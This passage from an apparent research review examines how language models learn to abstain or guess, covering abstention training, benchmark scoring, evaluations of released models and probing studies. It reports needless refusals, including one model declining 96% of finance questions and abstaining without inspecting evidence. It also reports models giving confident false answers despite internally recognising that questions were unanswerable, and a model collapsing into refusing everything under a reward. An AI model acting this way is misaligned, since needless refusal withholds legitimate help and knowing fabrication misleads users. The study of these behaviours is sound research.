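Luo and colleagues say the gains came with a minor penalty, because overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy can stay level while a model makes fewer mistakes of one kind and more of another. For OLMo 2 7B, the published recall, precision and accuracy together imply that about 45% of the test questions were unanswerable. They also imply that rewriting the harmful examples roughly doubled over-abstention, the share of answerable questions that the model refused, from about 11% to 24%. Recall rose by 16 points, more than over-abstention did, so the model did become better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

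Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many of the questions people ask are unanswerable. If 50 in 1,000 were, the rewritten data would, at these rates, produce about 8 more correct abstentions and over 120 more needless refusals. Real users would probably see fewer needless refusals than this, since test builders often choose answerable questions that look unanswerable, but the balance of correct abstentions to needless refusals would still be much worse than on the benchmark.

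### Paying a model to abstain

In reinforcement learning, a developer can set the price of abstaining directly. Jha and colleagues gave two small models 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a false one and r points for "I don't know", and tried several values of r. A model that is right with probability p expects 2p − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only when

$$p > \frac{1 + r}{2}$$

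The models were IBM's Granite 3.3 2B and Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, and the questions came from Indian medical entrance exams. Each question had four options, plus "I don't know" as a fifth. The table shows the percentage of each kind of response after training.

| r | Confidence needed to answer | Granite correct | Granite false | Granite abstained | Qwen correct | Qwen false | Qwen abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
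| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

With r at −0.5, a blind guess among four options has the same expected reward as abstaining, and neither model ever abstained. At the other end of the table, Qwen's correct answers fell by 12.6 points and its false ones by 29 points compared with the first row, while Granite stopped answering altogether.

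Granite's collapse into abstaining barely lowered its training reward. Abstaining on everything earns 0.3 points per question, while the more selective behavior it learned at r = 0 would have earned about 0.32. A reward that scores a careful model and a silent one almost equally is a poor training signal, especially for a weaker model, which can be sure of fewer answers. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points aren't meaningful, but the collapse is far too large to be chance.

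On competition mathematics, where the model writes its own answer, the reward failed for a different reason. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model sometimes does, and Granite had abstained on 0.03% of problems before training. With r at −0.25, it still never abstained. If pretraining and fine-tuning leave a model with almost no tendency to say "I don't know", a later reward for saying it may have almost no such answers to reinforce. A scarcity of admissions in earlier training could outlast post-training in this way.

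Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned Granite on data that included some abstentions. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". In the other, they used R-Tuning's rule and replaced the answers to questions Granite had got wrong. They expected the second version to do better but concluded that it did worse. They attribute this to its larger share of abstentions, which reached about 60% after fine-tuning and from which the model never recovered.

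Their results support this for mathematics but hardly for medicine. With r at −0.5, the version with random labels got 35% of the math problems right and 26% wrong, while R-Tuning's version got 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. On the medical questions with r at −0.25, R-Tuning's version gave more correct answers than the random-label version (47% against 39%) but also a few more false ones (45% against 40%).

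The random warm-up also looks less attractive when compared with plain reinforcement learning. Jha and colleagues point out that it reduced false answers on the math problems from 54% to 26%, while correct answers fell by about 11 percentage points. But a model trained with reinforcement learning and no warm-up got 66% right and 34% wrong. The model with the warm-up gave 8 points fewer false answers than that, but also 31 points fewer correct ones. The comparison isn't exact, because the two runs used different rewards for abstaining.

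### K2-Horizon's abstention data

*K2-Horizon* describes a much larger attempt, in which the K2 Team created its own questions to teach abstention. The team gathered passages from openly licensed sources and had a model write six short factual questions about each. It rejected questions that made sense only alongside the passage and checked that the passage supported the answers.

A model then reviewed every question and decided whether it had a stable public answer. Clearly dated historical facts kept their answers. If an answer depended on a particular source or moment, as with the calories in a product, a product recall or a current statistic, the reviewer replaced it with "I don't know". These labels are based on the question, regardless of whether the model being trained can answer it. R-Tuning would train a model to decline a question about a historical fact it could not recall, while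 the K2 Team's labels would train it to answer.

The team softened this by generating four responses to each question, with a prompt that allowed abstention, and keeping only the fully correct answers and the abstentions. The same question could therefore appear with both an answer and an abstention.

The team used reinforcement learning to train one version of its 375-billion-parameter model on 15,000 prompts, half for following instructions and half for recalling facts or abstaining.

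| Label | Correct answer | False answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an answer | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the model can recognize that a question has a stable answer, it should guess whenever it is more than 25% sure. If it can't, the reward favors abstaining. Half of these prompts carried each label, so a model that couldn't tell them apart would average 0.625 by always abstaining and at most 0.5 by always answering. Even a model that is certain of a fact should abstain if it estimates the chance of an "I don't know" label at more than 3/7, or about 43%. This reward mainly teaches the model to recognize the reviewer's categories.

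The team tested the flagship model at four points on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The shares below are calculated from the published accuracy and non-hallucination scores.

| Stage | Correct | False | Other, mainly abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.5% | 64.9% | 11.6% |
| Version trained to follow instructions and abstain | 23.8% | 60.4% | 15.8% |
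| After merging with four other versions | 24.5% | 49.2% | 26.3% |
| After final fine-tuning | 23.0% | 19.5% | 57.5% |

By the end of training, the model gave over two-thirds fewer false answers, while its correct answers fell by half a percentage point, a far better trade-off than in any of the small experiments. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to explain much of this improvement, because the version trained to abstain still answered 84% of the questions and got only 28% of those right. Merging its parameters with those of versions trained for search, office work, tool use and scientific reasoning helped more, and the final round of supervised fine-tuning helped most.

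The team's two mid-sized models provide similar evidence. After pretraining and mid-training, they had only fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, but they still avoided a false answer on about 70% of the questions they didn't get right, compared with 75% for the flagship. Imitating good examples seems to have been enough for most of the effect. However, the final fine-tuning used many kinds of data, from coding sessions to long documents, so the scores don't measure the effect of the abstention questions alone.

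### New kinds of question and new models

A model that learns to decline one kind of unanswerable question may still answer another. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting selected examples helped most on questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two kinds they had used to select the examples. On questions with missing context, it often did worse than rewriting randomly chosen examples.

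The 80 stock responses may be part of the problem. None was written for a particular question, so none could ask for the specific detail that was missing. For example, one response is that the model cannot verify the question's premises, which suits a question about Alice's social security number but doesn't help a dog owner who left out the dog's weight. Phi-4's bogus questions are similarly biased toward invented people and events rather than real questions that need one more fact.

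Labels can also fail to transfer between models. If a developer uses R-Tuning on a small model and then trains a larger one on the same data, the larger model learns to respond "I don't know" to questions it could have answered. A small model trained to imitate a large one's correct answers learns to answer questions beyond its own knowledge, which is the kind of fine-tuning that Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. The K2 Team produced its fine-tuning data mainly with two outside models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so any abstention in their output reflects gaps in the knowledge of the model that wrote it.

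Labels based on the question avoid this problem, but the right label depends on what tools the model has. "I don't know" is a sensible reply to a question about a current statistic if the model answers from memory, but an annoying one if it can search the web.

The choice of which examples to rewrite seems to carry over better between models. The two OLMo 2 models shared 41.5% of their most helpful examples and 49.5% of their most harmful ones, although one has seven times as many parameters. Gemma's rankings overlapped less with the others, and between 12.5% and 15.2% of its most harmful examples were among the most helpful for another model. Even so, when Luo and colleagues used the smallest model's ranking to choose examples for the other three, rewriting them generally worked much better than rewriting random ones. A developer could therefore use a small model to find the questions where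 an admission of ignorance would help most, and check against the large model only those whose answers it might know.

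## What released models do and what they represent internally

The Orwell question comes from a benchmark that Kirichenko and colleagues built from 20 datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and ran on 20 models in 2025. Two of those models were built from the same pretrained model, and so share a pretraining corpus, yet one's abstention rate on the unanswerable questions was 15 percentage points higher than the other's. Post-training can therefore change abstention a great deal. Researchers studying models' internal activity have also found that many models carry information about whether a question is answerable that doesn't show in their replies.

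### Abstention in the models of 2025

The benchmark's six scenarios are unknown answers, false premises, missing context, questions of opinion, questions whose answers have changed since the model's training data ended, and questions with an unclear intent, such as one about the legal drinking age that doesn't name a country. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the missing-context questions by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems. For example, a problem about a baker might be reduced to "How many loaves are left?"

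Llama 3.1 8B classified each response as an abstention or not, and its labels matched those of human judges 88% of the time. Corrections of a false premise, strong caveats and answers that covered several readings of a question all counted as abstentions, so the abstention rates are higher than they would be if only "I don't know" counted.

Abstention recall was nearly perfect on questions about things nobody can know, but close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had removed everything about the patient. MediQ is multiple choice, which may have encouraged the models to pick an option.

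Model size made almost no difference. Meta's Llama 3.1 had an average recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion. Larger models can store more facts, but those facts can't fill in a missing patient history.

### What each stage of post-training changed

Tülu 3 is an openly documented recipe for post-training Llama 3.1's base models. Its developers released a copy of the model after each stage, so Kirichenko and colleagues could test the stages separately. The last row of the table shows Meta's own post-trained versions of the same base models. All figures are percentages averaged over the datasets.

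| Model | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44 | 42 | 49 | 50 |
| Tülu, after supervised fine-tuning | 43 | 65 | 57 | 70 |
| Tülu, after preference training | 53 | 74 | 67 | 79 |
| Tülu, after reinforcement learning | 51 | 75 | 66 | 79 |
| Meta's post-trained version | 66 | 70 | 64 | 74 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved recall in most scenarios but sharply reduced it on questions with missing context, so the smaller model's average didn't rise. The researchers suggest that Tülu's fine-tuning data contains few questions of this kind, which applies the scarcity hypothesis to post-training data. Preference training then added ten points at both model sizes. Some of Tülu's gains may come from training on similar questions, because its training data includes examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources.

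The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, mostly in mathematics and instruction following. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such clear-cut rewards discourage models from expressing uncertainty. But scores fell by only one or two points on average, so these models are weak evidence for that effect.

Fine-tuning for reasoning, which trains a model to write out long working before it answers, did far more damage. DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 70B had a recall of 46%, compared with 66% for the Llama model it came from, and s1.1 32B had a recall of 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen 2.5 32B. The average loss was 24 percentage points, although both reasoning models were more accurate than the originals. The fine-tuning for s1.1 used only about 1,000 worked problems, so a small amount of text in which every question gets an answer may be enough to undo much of a model's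 earlier training to abstain.

The test itself may have caused part of the loss in recall, because the researchers added the words "Final Answer:" after s1.1 had finished reasoning. These words prompt a model to answer, much as "The answer was:" did in the Classical Chinese experiment. OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, so reasoning need not reduce recall this much. But when the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose while its recall generally stayed level or fell. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out.

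### Models in late 2026

None of those models is current. When Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched the AA-Omniscience test in November 2025, even the best models had net scores (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of false ones) only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, yet Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 48 and 46.

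Models with similar net scores can differ greatly in how often they answer falsely rather than decline. Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 46 means it answered about 22% falsely and declined or only partly answered 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published hallucination rate of 11% implies that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% falsely, and declined or only partly answered over a third. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, Fable 5.1 gave false answers to more than two-thirds, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

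Newer models don't always abstain more than older ones from the same company. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, and so gives more correct and more false answers. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on AA-Omniscience for accuracy but 15th for avoiding false answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the model's release.

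Some current models abstain too much for some uses. *FinCutBench* (2026) gave five models 1,800 multiple-choice questions about finance in January to September 2026, with and without an "I don't know" option. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chose correctly 53.8% of the time without the option. When it had the option, it declined to answer 96.4% of the questions and got 98.4% of the others right. If it would otherwise have made the same choices, about half of the answers it withheld were correct. Whether that is excessive depends on how much harm a mistake would do, but the model would be of little use to someone who wanted a best guess.

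How often a model abstains also varies from test to test. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 87.4% of the *FinCutBench* questions when allowed to. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which tests knowledge of Arctic science, the same model declined only 0.2% of questions that had the right answer among the options, while GPT-6 Astra declined 63.0%. Replacing each right answer with another wrong one raised abstention by an average of only five points across eight models, and the increase was statistically significant for just two of them, Astra and Fable 5.1. A model that can't identify the right answer should decline both versions, so a small increase is not always a fault. But GPT-5.6 Sol still chose a wrong option for the great majority of the altered questions.

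Several models do much better when they can look for evidence instead of relying on memory. In *EarthRecord* (2026), models used tools to answer questions about changes in satellite images. Twelve of the questions could not be answered from the available evidence, and each model tried each one three times.

| Model | Abstained when evidence was insufficient | Abstained on answerable recognition questions |
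|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 of 36 runs | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 35 of 36 runs | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 of 36 runs | 38.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32 of 36 runs | 32.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 of 36 runs | 0.0% |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol nearly always distinguished the two kinds of question. Astra had a perfect score in the first column, but its score in the second makes that less impressive. When Astra abstained on a recognition question, it had usually made only two tool calls and had not looked at an image.

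Two of the 2025 findings did hold up in somewhat newer models. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction for a robot, such as an instruction to fetch an object that isn't there. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, size had little effect on abstention, and more reasoning reduced it. Six models from several companies abstained an average of 41.3% of the time when the object was missing, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

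### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues offer the main rival to the corpus explanation. They accept that pretraining produces false answers, but argue that these persist because developers judge models by tests that treat abstention as failure. On such tests a guess always beats "I don't know", as with the stranger's birthday. If a correct answer scores 1, a penalty of L points for a false answer changes this. A model that is right with probability p then expects p − L(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if

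$$p > \frac{L}{1 + L}$$

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks featured on four well-known leaderboards. Nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know", including the science test GPQA, the programming test SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade replies to real users. The suggested score is 3 or 4 out of 10 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair reply containing hallucinations, so an invented answer may still score higher than an honest refusal.

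They then tested a simple way to reduce hallucination on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. A model answered each question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. The next table shows the results in percent, with the false answers calculated from the published scores. For the last two columns, they told the model with each question that abstaining would earn half as much as a correct answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer. The scores are out of 100 and apply that penalty.

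| Model | Correct, alone | Correct, with check | False, alone | False, with check | Score with stated rule, alone | Score with stated rule, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 | 14 | 17 |

The check removed between a third and more than two-thirds of the false answers, but it also lowered accuracy in all four models. A developer would reject it if they compared versions by accuracy alone, but would adopt it if they used the scores in the last two columns.

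Kalai and colleagues call questions that state their scoring "open rubrics" and recommend adding them to existing benchmarks. Their results suggest that applying a penalty and stating the scoring have different effects. Even when the questions didn't mention scoring, applying the penalty afterwards made the check worthwhile for every model. Stating the scoring helped the models adjust, and raised GPT-5's score without the check from 5 to 18, but the adjustment was far from complete. When the stated scoring was equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

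The check also appeared to help slightly on questions where abstaining earned no credit, but for these the researchers had the model pick the better answer when its answers disagreed, instead of abstaining. The gain of one or two points in most models therefore shows the value of a second attempt and gives developers no reason to train a model to abstain.

Another of their comparisons shows that changing only the prompt can greatly change how often a model abstains. On the ordinary SimpleQA questions, GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% and answered 20.8% falsely. When told to make its best guess and that only correct answers would earn credit, it declined 1.5% and answered 76.7% falsely. Its corpus and parameters were the same in both cases. Pretraining evidently doesn't fix how often a model abstains, though it may influence what the model does when the prompt doesn't include scoring rules.

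The review establishes that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but not how far they have acted on it. Microsoft trained phi-4 to decline more questions even though its SimpleQA score fell, and a developer that cared only about accuracy wouldn't release a model that abstains as often as GPT-6 Astra. The incentive also can't directly explain why base models answer unanswerable questions, since these models have had no post-training.

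Benchmarks could still affect models' answers through the choice of training text. The K2 Team chose its mix of training text using benchmarks that don't test abstention. If other developers do the same, their corpora could contain few admissions of ignorance. The benchmark and corpus explanations would then describe different parts of the same process.

### What a comparison of released models leaves open

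Outsiders can't tell whether training text explains the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1, because Google and Anthropic don't publish their corpora or their post-training data. The gap could come from a web filter, a set of fine-tuning examples, a reward for abstaining or a combination of these. Comparing successive models from one company doesn't help much, because the company may change all of these factors at once. Outsiders also can't exclude the effect of post-training by testing the base models, because the companies don't release them.

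Open models allow a partial comparison. Meta's post-trained 8B model had a recall of 66% and the finished Tülu version 51%, although both started from the same base model. Post-training alone raised the share of AA-Omniscience questions that K2-Horizon's flagship declined from about 12% to over half. Differences in post-training can therefore be large enough to explain the gaps between commercial models. The corpus could still matter, since a model that starts with a stronger tendency to abstain might need less post-training or keep the habit in more situations. To test that, researchers would have to give the same post-training to base models that differ only in their corpora.

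Web pages collected since 2023 contain text written by chatbots, including refusals, so a model may learn in pretraining some of what another company taught its own model in post-training. This makes the effects of the two stages even harder to separate.

### Whether models recognize unanswerable questions

A model that answers an unanswerable question may not recognize that the question can't be answered, in which case it would need to learn which questions are unanswerable. Or it may recognize this and answer anyway, and then a few examples of how to respond might be enough.

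Early evidence that models recognize unanswerable questions came from Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory Unanswerablity*. They gave three models with 11 to 30 billion parameters questions paired with passages, many of which didn't contain the answer. They recorded each model's internal activity as it produced the first token of its reply. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on 800 examples to predict from this activity whether the question was answerable.

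With ordinary prompts, the probes had F1 scores between 75.5 and 90.4 out of 100, while the models' own replies scored between 5.7 and 46.3. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions found with the share of flagged questions that were unanswerable. Probes trained on the models' first layer, which represents words without their context, scored below 50, so the wording alone doesn't explain the result.

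Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable also made a large difference. On Google search queries, the score of Flan-T5, the smallest of the three models, rose from 5.7 to 85.6, but performance on answerable questions fell by about eight points on average. To test whether the models use the signal, the researchers erased it from one model's activity, and that model's score for recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2.

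This is good evidence that the models could have declined many of the questions they answered. It is weak evidence about pretraining, because all three models had already been instruction-trained, and that training may have included reading tests with unanswerable questions. Checking whether a passage contains an answer is also easier than checking one's memory.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, covering unknown answers, passages without the answer, and sets of documents with one necessary document removed. For each question x they measured the margin

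$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x)$$

where z_answer is the model's score for the likeliest first token that begins an answer, and z_abstain is its score for the likeliest one that begins an abstention. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable as the abstaining one (e to the power 3.25). The sign of the margin matched what the models went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

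In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the answerable one had the higher margin 81% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The models were therefore more likely to abstain when they should, but they often failed to, answering about 27% of the unanswerable questions. They also declined to answer about 32% of the answerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model involved in this decision. They put an adjustable gate on every attention head, which moves information between words, and on every block that processes each word separately. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, first while pushing all the gates open and then while pushing them all closed. Gates that resisted the push marked the parts that mattered, a median of 5.2% of the total. The parts they call commitment-promoting tended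 to come early in the network, and the parts they call abstention-promoting tended to come late. They conclude that models build up a tendency to answer, which a later correction often fails to reverse.

Amplification experiments support this account. When the researchers moderately amplified the parts that promote abstention, the models answered 19.7% of unanswerable questions, down from 29.6%, but needless abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Even amplifying these parts a thousandfold didn't eliminate false answers, while strongly amplifying the other group nearly eliminated needless abstentions.

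Removing the parts thought to promote committing to an answer made the models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). It also made them much worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. These parts seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable, so describing them as a push toward answering is too simple.

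The researchers also trained a small network to predict from the activity of these parts alone whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, and it cut needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. By this measure, about two-fifths of the models' wrong decisions came from poor use of information that was present. The other three-fifths could reflect questions that the models didn't represent as unanswerable, or information that the small network didn't detect.

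### Recognition during reasoning and after training to abstain

Reasoning models write out their working, which gives another way to check whether they recognize that a question is unanswerable. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five of these models math problems with missing or contradictory information. (This is a different team from the one that made up animals and foods.) Although the prompt allowed "I don't know", the models abstained on only 17% to 54% of the unanswerable problems in the main test. Otherwise, they invented the missing information or kept reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

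The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at several points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model correctly abstained at least once. Repeated interruptions give a model many chances to say "I don't know", so the researchers also asked it to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and it often could. But that question tells the model the problem is unanswerable. Probes are more convincing because they don't prompt the model. By the end of the reasoning, most probes classified over 80% of problems correctly.

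Liu and colleagues used such probes to monitor the models and encourage them to abstain. In the weakest model, abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 17% to 61%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell by one percentage point. The model had enough information to abstain far more selectively than it did by default.

If so, training a model to abstain may mostly teach it to use what it already represents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, tested this by splitting the benefit of such training into two parts. Let c be the share of questions a model answers, and r₀ its error rate when it answers everything. Its error rate on the questions it still answers is then

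$$r = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

where G_ans is the net share of answers that training corrected, and G_dis is the share of abstentions that fell on questions the original model got wrong. Suppose a model originally gets 40% of questions wrong and now answers 70% of them. If 85% of its abstentions replace wrong answers, its error rate is 20.7%. If training also corrects a net 5% of the answers it gives, the rate falls to 15.7%.

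One study compared TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers and penalizes false ones, with a sampling method that left the original model unchanged. The sampling method generated several answers to each question and abstained when they differed too much in meaning. Across three models and three tests, 84.3% of TruthRL's abstentions and 84.6% of the sampling method's abstentions replaced wrong answers. TruthRL did better overall only because its answers had improved. Training to abstain added almost nothing to what the original models' uncertainty already indicated about when to abstain.

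Training a model only for accuracy often weakened its own confidence signals, but a newly trained probe could still recover most of the information. This may help explain the AbstentionBench results for reasoning models, since training that rewards only correct answers could make a model less likely to express uncertainty that it still represents internally.

### A default refusal, and where it comes from

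*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study of its Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a different mechanism. When a user asks a question, a group of internal features that lead the model to say it can't answer is active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group. The model answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declines when asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers suppressed the default features, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

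The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Its training text evidently included his name often enough to suppress the refusal, but not enough about his papers for the model to answer correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues give a different account, in which the tendency to answer comes first and abstention is a late correction. Both accounts may be right about the models they describe. Anthropic studied questions about people in one commercial model, while Nguyen and colleagues studied other kinds of unanswerable question in small open models. Different post-training could produce different mechanisms.

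Of these studies, Anthropic's most clearly indicates what each stage of training contributes. The default refusal depends on the format of a conversation between a user and an assistant, so post-training probably created it. A model must learn which names are familiar mainly from its pretraining corpus, where most of them appear. Evidence from base models suggests that pretraining also supplies a sense of uncertainty. GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and disagreement among Mistral 7B's sampled answers identified many of its errors before it was trained to abstain.

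If that division is right, post-training can build a working refusal even when the corpus contains few admissions of ignorance. More of them might still help with the Karpathy question, but only if they concerned missing details about well-known people, as when a biographer writes that nobody knows the exact date of Shakespeare's birth. A forum user's comment that they have never heard of Michael Batkin would not be an example of this kind.
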